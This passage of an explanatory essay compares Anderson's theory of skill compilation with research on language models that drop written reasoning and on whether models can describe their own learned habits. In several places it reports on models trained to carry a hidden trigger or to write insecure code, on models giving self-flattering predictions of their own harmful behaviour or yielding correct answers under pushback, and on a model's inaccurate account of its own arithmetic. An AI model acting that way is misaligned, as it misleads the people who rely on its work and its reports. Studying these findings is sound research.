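This makes the remaining steps and the answer as probable as possible, given only the problem. When *s* reaches *m*, only the answer is left.

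Most of the experiments used GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 117 million weights. The written steps for two nine-digit numbers take 246 tokens. The researchers deleted eight tokens per pass through 808,000 problems, so deleting them all took about 31 passes, or 25 million presentations of a problem. The model then answered 99% of the test problems correctly, compared with 100% when it wrote the steps, and it was 11 times faster. A copy trained from the start on problems and answers without the steps got none right. The model needed the steps to learn the task but not to perform it afterwards, much as Anderson's learner needs a period of interpretation first.

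The training was fragile. In the experiment with seven-digit numbers, the model failed to learn when the researchers deleted 16 tokens per pass instead of 8. With nine-digit numbers, one run succeeded and another that differed only in its random seed failed, so the 99% figure comes from the successful run. Anderson valued gradual compilation as a safeguard against faulty procedures, but here the deletions had to be gradual because each one suddenly changed what the model had to predict.

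### What the model compiled

There are about 800 million billion pairs of nine-digit numbers, so the model can't have stored the answers the way the practised caller stores Mary's number. It must have learned something that works for nine-digit numbers in general. Anderson's original theory allows general productions of this kind, but the revised version doesn't. On this task, GPT-2 fits the original theory better than people do.

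The model still writes the answer one digit at a time, up to 18 digits, and can use each digit to work out the next. Because the units come first, the answer itself may serve as a partial record of the calculation.

The theory's fifth prediction was that practice merges steps and ends recitation, but makes the skill less general. Deng and colleagues trained their model to stop writing the steps, so their result is weak evidence about whether practice alone ends recitation. Anderson's geometry student stopped reciting the postulate without being asked to, which makes that case more informative.

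It also does not show that the steps merged. The model may still carry out all of them in its internal activity, and Deng and colleagues think it spreads them across the positions of the problem's digits. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) used the same idea in an earlier method. It trained one network to imitate the internal activity of another that was writing out its steps, and compared the result to people who jump to a conclusion once they have thoroughly absorbed a concept. With GPT-2 Small, that method reached 97% accuracy on four-digit numbers but only 10% on five-digit ones.

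The researchers tested each model on numbers of the same length as those it had practised, so it is unknown how much generality compilation loses, if any. They could find out by giving numbers of other lengths both to the finished model and to one that still writes its steps. If compilation makes a model less general, the finished model should do worse than the other on those lengths.

### Word problems

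The same method worked less well on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems in words. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Writes the steps | Steps deleted gradually | Trained on answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41 | 30 | 13 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44 | 35 | 17 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 74 | 31 | 28 |
| Mistral 7B | 68 | 51 | 38 |

Gradually deleting the steps always worked better than training on answers alone, but every model still did worse than when it wrote the steps. Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, did best of the four with written steps, but barely beat GPT-2 Small without them. Evidently, a model that does a task well with written steps may not learn to do it well without them.

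The word problems were harder even though their written steps were much shorter, typically about 20 tokens compared with 246 for multiplication. Multiplication always follows the same sequence, while each word problem requires the model to choose which operations to perform. One would expect this difference from the theory, because composition merges productions that repeatedly fire in the same order. The models also had fewer word problems to practise on, about 378,000, which may have contributed.

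### Deleting all the steps at once

In the same year, other researchers removed the written steps all at once instead of gradually. They had Llama 2 70B Chat, an open Meta model, answer questions using written steps, and kept the answers it reached consistently. They then fine-tuned the model to give those answers without the steps. They compared this to driving to work, which takes conscious planning on the first day and hardly any after many repetitions.

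One task was to join the last letters of two words, so that "Edgar Bob" gives "rb". The model got 30% right when it answered directly and 44.5% when it first rephrased the question. After fine-tuning, it got 98% right without rephrasing. Compiling a procedure makes a learner faster at it, but doesn't by itself explain why the model did more than twice as well as the procedure it learned from. Much of the difference probably came from selecting consistent answers, which were cleaner examples than the model's typical work. Fine-tuning on consistent answers that the model had given without rephrasing also raised the score, to 69.5%.

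Another task was to follow a description of coin flips and say which side was up. Rephrasing raised the score from 56.1% to 77.2%, and the fine-tuned model scored 75.7% without it. This looks more like compilation. The fine-tuned model's accuracy also depended less on the prompt's wording, which is the opposite of the predicted loss of generality.

The researchers found no such loss in a third task either, judging which of two answers to a question was better. The written method listed criteria, scored both answers on each, and combined the scores. After training on one collection of conversations, the model gave its verdict in four tokens and agreed with human judges more often than the written method did, even on a separate benchmark. Anderson's theory is compatible with this result, because varied practice can produce general skills and the model had practised on questions about many subjects.

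The attempt failed on GSM8K. Unlike Deng and colleagues, these researchers removed all the steps at once and trained on the model's own majority answers, of which only 57% were correct. In Anderson's account, a learner compiles sequences that have succeeded, and agreement among several attempts is a poor sign of success when the model often makes the same mistake. The wrong answers probably don't fully explain the failure, because Deng and colleagues' models also lost accuracy on GSM8K.

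### Shorter answers from newer models

Later researchers have mostly tried to shorten a model's reasoning where it isn't needed. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) compared training on a stronger model's long reasoning with training on its quick answers. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the model trained on quick answers gave responses 27 times shorter, with accuracy 4.6% lower. If that difference is in percentage points, accuracy fell from about 37.6% to 33%. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the model lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing.

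Models trained on a mixture of long reasoning for hard questions and quick answers for easy ones scored 38.9%, slightly better than those trained on long reasoning alone. People divide their effort in a similar way. Models trained on a random mixture could also answer quickly, reason at length or do something in between. Models trained on only one kind of example could not do all three. In the human theory, by contrast, compilation leaves the stated rule in place, and a person can return to working step by step.

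*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) reports larger gains on competition mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning raised a model's average score with its thinking mode off from 21.8 to 51.4, but barely changed its score with the mode on (67.7 to 66.9). Learning from a teacher with its thinking mode on raised the model's mode-off score to 50.8, while a teacher with the mode off raised it only to 23.8, so the improvement seems to come from the written reasoning.

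However, it may be wrong to call this compilation. Switching off the thinking mode removes the separate reasoning before the answer, but the trained model may still write out its steps in the answer itself, in which case it has moved them rather than learned to omit them. Counting the tokens in its answers before and after training would help show whether this happened.

*Program Distillation* (2026) instead moves the skill out of the model by turning the model's reasoning into a computer program that runs without it. The program counts as procedural knowledge in Anderson's sense, and unlike a change in the weights, it is text that a person can inspect and correct.

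### A procedure that the student never saw

The steps of a multiplication apply to one problem, whereas *From Execution to Capability* (2026) tried to transfer general procedures for scientific programming. The researchers compared a model's successful and failed programs and had another model write procedures to prevent the recurring mistakes. One procedure is to check that arrays (tables of numbers) of different dimensions line up as intended before combining them.

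Just putting the procedures in the prompt raised a 27-billion-weight model from 12 to 17 correct solutions out of 80. A 9-billion-weight model solved seven with or without them. The researchers call this an abstraction–execution gap. In Anderson's terms, the smaller model, like the geometry students, had the rule but lacked a good enough way to interpret it.

The researchers therefore had the larger model write solutions with the procedures in view, and trained the smaller one on the finished programs alone. A second copy of the smaller model trained on solutions that the larger model had written without the procedures. Neither copy had the procedures in its prompt during the test. Each main problem consists of several sub-steps, and the figures are percentages correct:

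| Training of the 9B model | All 80 main problems | 30 held-out main problems | 140 held-out sub-steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.75 | 3.33 | 29.29 |
| On solutions written without the procedures | 13.75 | 6.67 | 26.40 |
| On solutions written with the procedures | 20.00 | 10.00 | 27.86 |

The first column includes problems that the researchers used to develop the method, so the held-out problems, which they set aside for the final test, are a better measure. The three models solved one, two and three of these, respectively. On the held-out sub-steps, both trained models did slightly worse than the untrained one. Of the nine additional main problems that the best model solved, five were among the 35 that had also supplied training examples, and two were among the 15 that the researchers had used to choose between versions.

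The training seems to have helped mostly with familiar problems. This would fit a skill that becomes less general with practice, but it would equally fit a model that had partly memorised solutions. The study also can't show whether practice stops a model from reciting procedures, because the smaller model learned from solved examples and never had the procedures to recite.

Giving the models the procedures after training made them perform worse, especially the one trained on procedure-guided solutions. The researchers consider this consistent with a compiled skill but not proof of one. There is no obvious reason in ACT why seeing a rule should weaken a production that already follows it. A simpler explanation is that the models were trained on prompts without procedures, so adding the procedures made the prompts unlike those in training.

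According to *From Execution to Capability*, SKILL0, also from 2026, gives a model written skills during reinforcement learning and gradually removes them. This method is closer to Anderson's account, in which the learner starts with the rule and gradually stops needing it.

### A gap that more writing narrows

In *Think with Skills*, Zhou, Yue and colleagues (2026) start from Anderson's 1982 paper. They compare a software agent with written instructions to a medical student who has memorised descriptions of operations but never treated a patient. They define the "skill proceduralization gap" as the distance between receiving expert guidance and turning it into a procedure the agent can carry out for the task at hand.

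Their remedy is to have the model write a plan in pseudocode, a form halfway between ordinary language and a program. The plan has numbered steps with inputs and outputs, says what to do if a check fails, and states how to recognise success. The model keeps the plan in its context and consults it before each action. Zhou and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on SkillsBench, a set of tasks that come with instructions written by experts:

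| Version of the model | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Uses the instructions directly | 35 |
| Writes a plan first, without further training | 45 |
| Fine-tuned on plans and their execution | 60 |
| Also trained with reinforcement learning | 62 |

The paper calls writing the plan "proceduralization", but this is nearly the reverse of what Anderson meant, because the model writes more steps than before and still has the expert's instructions in its context. With the plan, the model is still interpreting a stated rule, but does it better. The improvement from 35% to 45% suggests that poor interpretation caused some of the failures.

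The further gain from fine-tuning is harder to interpret, because the smaller model may have learned to use the tools better rather than to plan better. Its training examples came from a stronger model and showed that model carrying out the whole task as well as planning it. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to train another copy of the smaller model on the same examples with the plans removed.

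### How much a model can do silently

A language model computes each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers. If one calculation depends on the result of another, it has to happen in a later layer. When the model writes a result down, it can use that result from the first layer onward when computing the next token. Without written steps, the number of layers limits how many calculations can build on one another before each token, and training doesn't add layers.

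This limit applies to steps that depend on earlier ones, and the total number of steps can be much larger. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and learned to leave out 246 tokens of written working, presumably because it can calculate many of the partial products at the same time.

Deng and colleagues seem to have reached a limit with 11-digit numbers. They could delete part of the working and keep accuracy above 70% at four times the original speed, but they could not delete all of it. They attribute this to the model's limited capacity. But they also cite other researchers who trained GPT-2 Small to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits without written steps, by mixing short and long numbers in the training. GPT-2 Small's twelve layers can therefore be enough for 11 digits, and the failure must be at least partly due to how Deng and colleagues trained the model.

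Even two steps can be hard for a model that learned the facts separately. Suppose it learns from one document that an invented woman studied at a certain university, and from another that the university opened in 1911. The question of when her university opened is a two-hop question, because the model has to get from the woman to the university and from there to the year. If it writes down the name of the university first, it only has to answer two easy questions. But if it has to answer immediately, it must find the university in an early enough layer for later layers to look up the year. A model that has learned both facts may still fail because it finds the university too late.

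The two-document version of the chatbot test had this structure, and models mostly failed it. But they also had to act on what they found, so combining the facts may not have been the only difficulty.

Compilation would help with particular cases. A person who often has to say when this woman's university opened will soon answer without thinking of the university, and training a model on the same question and answer should have a similar effect. But the model would learn an answer that is useful only for this woman. A model needs a general ability to combine any two facts without writing out the steps, and a fair test of that ability has to use pairs of facts that the model has never practised together.

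### Who decides what to practise

People compile a skill as they use it, but a model learns nothing from the problems it solves for its users. So Deng and colleagues had to choose the task, supply the problems, and decide which steps to delete and how quickly. Deleting steps from the end instead of the beginning worked much worse. They suspect that the last steps are harder to do without writing them out because these steps depend on the earlier ones and the model has little room left to compute them.

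In *Procedural Memory Distillation*, Liu, Bansal and colleagues (2026) rely more on the model's own experience. Their model tries each training problem several times, a program checks the answers, and the model writes notes on what distinguished its successes from its failures. One copy of the model then acts as a teacher with these notes in its context. The student can't see the notes, but training moves its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. The notes change as the model improves, and after training the student works without them.

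On a set of multiple-choice science questions, this raised Qwen3-8B's score from 47.9% to 77.2%. A similar method that used only feedback on the current attempts reached 74.4%, so most of the gain did not depend on the notes. The score fell to 65% when the notes came from an untrained model and stayed fixed during training. Liu and colleagues conclude that such notes go out of date as the model improves, much as a beginner's tips may stop being useful to someone more skilled.

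This is closer to Anderson's account, because the lessons come from the learner's own successes and failures and training then builds them into the weights. But unlike Anderson's student, who stopped mentioning the postulate, this student used words such as "strategy" and "lesson" more often in its answers as training went on, even though it had no notes to read. It had learned at least partly to talk like its teacher.

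## What models can say about skills learned from examples

In Anderson's theory, people forget a stated rule because they stop using it, not because of compilation itself. This is a weaker claim than the one many people believe, that a practised skill cannot be put into words, as when a cyclist cannot explain how to keep a bicycle upright. The theory is less clear about people who learn from examples and never hear a rule.

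### Skills that people cannot explain

In the 1960s, the psychologist Arthur Reber had people memorise strings of letters. The strings followed an artificial grammar, a set of rules about which letter may follow which, but Reber did not mention the rules until the memorising was over. The learners then judged whether new strings followed the rules. They did much better than chance but could explain few of their judgments. In a later study, people did worse when Reber told them at the start to look for the rules. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) notes that not every study has found this harm.

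Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent reported a similar split in 1984. Their volunteers ran a simulated sugar factory and tried to keep its output at 9,000 tonnes by choosing the number of workers. With workers counted in hundreds and output in thousands of tonnes, the computer used this rule:

new output = 2 × workers − previous output + *r*

Here *r* was randomly −1, 0 or 1. For example, if the factory had just produced 7,000 tonnes, 800 workers would next produce about 9,000. With practice, people controlled the factory better but got no better at answering questions about it.

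Berry and Broadbent also found the reverse when they explained to people how to reach the target. People then answered the questions better but controlled the factory no better, which is a knowing-doing gap in healthy adults. Their control improved when they both heard the explanation and had to think aloud as they worked, much as writing out the steps can help a model apply a rule.

These learners may have known more than they managed to say. In 1984, Dulany, Carlson and Dewey asked people to mark the letters that made a string right or wrong, and the marks predicted their judgments well. People can also run the factory without a rule, by remembering what worked in a similar situation.

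Neither experiment tests the sixth prediction, that a learner may lose the ability to state a practised rule through disuse, because the people who learned by practice had no stated rule to lose. To test this in a model, researchers could teach it a stated rule, train it to follow the rule without ever reciting it, and then ask it for the wording. Models do not forget facts just because time passes, so researchers would need to compare it with a second copy given the same amount of unrelated training. Baines and colleagues' experiment with the crew charter came fairly close to this test. Their model could still recite the charter after training on examples, but those examples had taught it a rival habit instead of the charter.

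### Models that describe their own training

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and others fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without describing it, then asked the models about themselves. Some models learned to prefer gambles to safe rewards. Another learned to write insecure code and, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), could state "The code I write is insecure". In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues note that the prompts contained no cues to the trained behaviour, so the models could not have inferred the answer by reading their earlier choices.

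Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments on open models. The third used a game in which the model tries to get someone to say a target word without saying it first.

| What the examples taught | Model | One of the questions | Answers that matched the training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | Gemma 2 9B | Do you prefer risk or safety? | 100 |
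| Writing insecure code | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Do you write secure or insecure code? | 82 |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | Gemma 2 27B | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 72 |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | Gemma 2 27B | The same | 68 |

Some of these questions are easy to get right by luck. A model that guesses between "risk" and "safety" is right half the time, and one of the questions about "ring" contains the word itself. The tables also give no scores for untrained models. The closest thing to a control is a test in which the researchers gave the coding model the internal change that makes a model call itself a risk-taker. It then called its code insecure about 20% of the time, so the 82% is unlikely to come from a general readiness to admit faults.

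Plunkett and colleagues asked for much more detail. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom always chose between two options of one kind. Macbeth, for instance, was shopping for a condo. Every option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the character chose the one with the higher score:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₅*x*₅

Each *x* is the value of an attribute on a common scale, and each *w* is the importance the character gives it. The researchers drew the *w*s at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the *w*s. They then estimated from new choices how much weight the models actually gave each attribute, and asked the models in separate prompts to report those weights.

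The correlation between the reports and the weights the models used was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The original models, which had not seen the choices, scored 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense cannot explain the result. But even at 0.54, the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights.

The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters. For the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. When people report the weights behind their own decisions, the correlation has reached about 0.80 in the most favourable study and has been much lower in others. These models seem to have needed practice in answering that kind of question, like Jang and colleagues' models, which learned to retrieve new capitals by practising on old ones.

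Compilation does not predict any of this. A production for choosing condos would not by itself enable a model choosing for Macbeth to produce a sentence about ceilings. The theory does allow people, at least, to notice what their choices have in common and store the pattern as a fact. The models had no obvious opportunity to do this, because nobody asked them during training to describe the choices.

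### One change with two effects

Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether their models introspect. Training on choices may instead have taught the models to give reports that match those choices, without any introspection.

The steering vectors that Wang and colleagues studied show how this could happen with risk, because the same vector changed both the model's choices and its description of itself. Bozoukov and colleagues found similar results with the insecure code and the word game. Adding a single directly trained vector made the coding model describe its code as insecure in 87% of answers.

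Similarly, a gloomy mood can make a person choose cautiously and also call themselves cautious, and the description is right even if they never reflect on their choices. Bozoukov and colleagues found that the vectors for risk and for insecure code had almost nothing in common. That counts against a general ability to inspect habits, or at least one that training activates in the same way each time.

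It is harder to explain reports of more complicated habits with a single vector. Wang and colleagues found that one fixed vector could even make a model take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, but the model did not report the trigger. Betley and others had earlier had more success in getting models to report triggers. A general push towards risk also cannot produce the 500 separate weights in Plunkett and colleagues' study. For those, training would have to link each character's name to several preferences that the model can use both to make choices and to report them.

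A shared cause is also not guaranteed. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, derived steering vectors for risk in several ways and added them to four open models without training the models. They measured behaviour with two gambling games, one about turning over cards and one about pumping up a balloon before it bursts, and self-description with two personality questionnaires. To compare effects, they used the typical spread of results from random vectors as the unit and ignored anything below 3.5 units:

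| Source of the vector | Median effect on behaviour | Median effect on self-description |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of people who take risks | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

When the researchers combined two vectors with opposite signs, the model usually reported one attitude to risk while its choices moved the other way. A model could therefore gamble more without describing itself as a gambler, or describe itself as one without gambling more.

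Unlike Betley and others, Kocielnik and colleagues did not train their models, so these vectors don't refute the earlier results. The vectors taken from choices also kept only 7% of their effect in the other game, so they may have represented something like "turn over more cards" and little about risk in general. Such a narrow habit is closer to a production, and the models' self-reports contained almost nothing about it.

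### Reports that would fit any assistant

The invented preferences had an advantage as a test because nobody could guess them. A model's ordinary habits are easier to guess, so a correct description of them may show only that the model knows how AI assistants tend to behave.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared how 12 models behaved in nine sets of tests with how the models predicted they would behave. Some were versions of the same model with and without reasoning. One set of tests measured, for each subject, how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was only 0.04 when the models had a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions.

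When the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the correlation was 0.28. It rose further, to 0.35, when they used the average of other models' answers about themselves. Asking a model about itself mostly made its answers more flattering. It estimated its own rate of harmful behaviours to be 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's.

Self-reports from recent models in the study, such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were no more accurate than those from smaller models, though the results are uncertain enough that a modest improvement is possible. The conclusion is also weaker for some tests. For example, models largely agree on which academic subjects are hard, so there is little behaviour specific to any one model for it to report.

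People make similar mistakes. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers most often chose the pair on the far right, said they chose it for its quality, and denied that its position had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with the same common-sense theories an onlooker would use. Their evidence, like Blandfort and Pawar's, was that outsiders gave much the same answers.

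Blandfort and Pawar explain their result in terms close to Anderson's. They suggest that a rate across many situations exists "only procedurally, as the policy in the weights", and is not present in the model's activity at any one moment. This could reconcile their findings with the condo experiment. The weight that GPT-4o gives to ceiling height affects each decision, so the model could report it by drawing on whatever produces that decision. How often a model gives in to objections, however, is a pattern across hundreds of conversations that isn't present in any single answer.

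Other results are consistent with this. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict their own answers failed mostly when those answers were long, and were no better than other models at predicting whether a user's hints would sway them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets such work more generously, suggesting that models do predict themselves better than they predict others, because they can use learned concepts. It adds that this does not show explicit awareness of their own processing.

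### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together, the two results gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model instead described the method taught in schools, in which you add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and add the tens.

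The model learned its explanation of addition from people's descriptions of written arithmetic, but it learned to add by predicting sums. Neither kind of training required the explanation to match the method, so this is not a case of a model that once followed a rule and can no longer state it. The model can also add by writing out its working in columns, and its explanation would be roughly correct for that method.

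A cyclist who cannot explain how they balance at least knows that they lack an explanation, but Claude gave a fluent one, and a listener without access to its internal activity would have had no reason to doubt it.

### Judging grammar and answering questions about it

Most adults speak their first language well without being able to state its grammar. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, looked for a similar gap in models across 101 languages. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The points system acts as a guide" and "The points system act as a guide". In a direct test, a model was right if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability. In a second test, the prompt contained both sentences, and the model had to pick the grammatical one by answering 1 or 2.

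In Google's Gemma 3 models, the direct test usually gave the better score. These are the differences between the two scores, in percentage points, for the smallest and the largest model after the training that turns them into assistants:

| Amount of text in the language on the web | 1 billion weights | 27 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (7 languages, including English) | 22.8 | 3.8 |
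| Large (38 languages) | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Little or none (36 languages) | 3.5 | 4.7 |

Where text is plentiful, the gap shrinks as models get larger. It starts small in the last row because the models score not far above chance on the direct test, so they have little knowledge that a question could fail to reveal.

Choosing between 1 and 2 does not require a model to articulate anything, although Chen and Jumelet describe the difference as grammatical knowledge that a model cannot articulate. An ordinary speaker could pass both tests without knowing what a verb is. The second test is also harder for reasons unrelated to grammar, because the model must understand the question and link a sentence to its number. The questions in the children's card game were unequal in a similar way. Models without the assistant training show the difference too, which suggests that the form of the question is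 partly responsible.

Gemma 4 appears to reverse the pattern, scoring 6.2 points higher on the questions than on the direct test. This is because assistant training lowered its direct score (from 85.6% to 76.1%) more than its score on the questions (from 84.4% to 82.3%), not because it learned to express more.

Song and Mahowald (2025) used a control much like Blandfort and Pawar's in an earlier study of English, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They tested whether a model's answers about grammar matched its own probabilities better than they matched the probabilities of another model with nearly the same knowledge. Across 21 open models, they found little evidence that the answers draw on special access to what the model knows. To find out whether models can state the grammar they use, researchers would still have to ask for the rule itself and compare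 it with the model's choices. Ideally, they would allow written reasoning, since Chen and Jumelet switched it off.

### When thinking in words does harm

If some skills are hard to put into words, trying to do so may make performance worse. Liu and colleagues used this idea to make predictions about models. They took six tasks on which psychologists had found that thinking in words harms people, and compared models that answered directly with models that reasoned in writing first. GPT-4o took part in all six:

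| Task | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Judging strings from an artificial grammar | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Recognising a face among five | 64% | 51.2% |
| Learning categories that have exceptions | 2.9 rounds | 12.5 rounds |
| Spotting a contradiction | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| Judging water levels in tilted cups | 38% | 40% |
| Choosing the best of four apartments, when one is clearly better | 80% | 87% |

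The prediction from human studies held for the first three tasks. In the grammar task, the model saw 15 correct strings and judged whether a new one was correct. Half the time, the new string had one wrong letter. Most of the nine models did worse with written reasoning, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not. On a smaller set of problems, OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before it answers, scored 57.7%, while GPT-4o scored 94% answering directly. That 36-point difference is the largest in the grammar task, but it compares two different models.

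All six models that could process images scored lower on the face task after reasoning. Liu and colleagues think both people and models fail at the two tasks because language is poorly suited to describing complex letter patterns and small differences between faces that fit the same description.

The third task resembles a skill with an easily stated rule that has exceptions. The model sorted ten vehicles into two groups over repeated rounds, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the group for eight of the vehicles, and the licence plate identified each vehicle individually. When GPT-4o answered directly, it usually had all ten right by the third round. When it reasoned first, it typically stayed at eight because it kept applying the simple rule to the two exceptions, even though their correct answers were in its context. A strongly worded instruction to match the licence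 plates removed this disadvantage, so the model could reach the right answers by reasoning but did not use that method without being told to.

The prediction failed for the other three tasks, and Liu and colleagues give a different reason for each. People became worse at spotting a contradiction after explaining how both statements could be true. Those volunteers had no training in logic, whereas models are trained on a great deal of it. Even so, reasoning lowered the scores of Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro on most of these problems. In the cup task, people do better when they imagine the tilting movement than when they think in words. Models have no experience of movement, and reasoning did not significantly change their performance. In the apartment task, people saw 48 facts for four seconds each and had to rely on memory, whereas the models had every fact in their context and could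 add up the advantages.

The apartment result may be weaker evidence about models than it seems, because the human effect is doubtful. In 2015, Nieuwenstein and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with a large sample and found no benefit from distracting people instead of letting them think.

The reasons for the three failures are plausible, but with enough known differences between people and models, one can explain almost any result after seeing it. Liu and colleagues partly answer this objection by comparing their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons of models with and without written reasoning. In 100,000 random draws of 50 earlier results, they never found an average loss as large as their own. Human failures are therefore a good guide to where written reasoning might do harm, though they cannot establish what will happen on a particular task.

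The grammar task also does not test compiled skill. Reber's learners had memorised their strings beforehand, while the models had theirs in the context and their weights did not change. Both judged well from examples and did worse when they looked for a rule to state.

Nobody seems to have repeated the six tasks on later reasoning models, but other studies report similar harm. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended reasoning helped models with questions about what a speaker really means, but on some trick questions and questions about simple physics it could lead them away from a correct first answer. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning went together with more failures on questions about what other people believe. Hard questions could cause both the length and the failures, but limiting the number of reasoning tokens reduced the problem, so length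 itself seems to cause some of the failures. Neither study chose its tasks because thinking in words makes people worse at them, so the results extend the finding that written reasoning can lower a model's score, but not the comparison with people.
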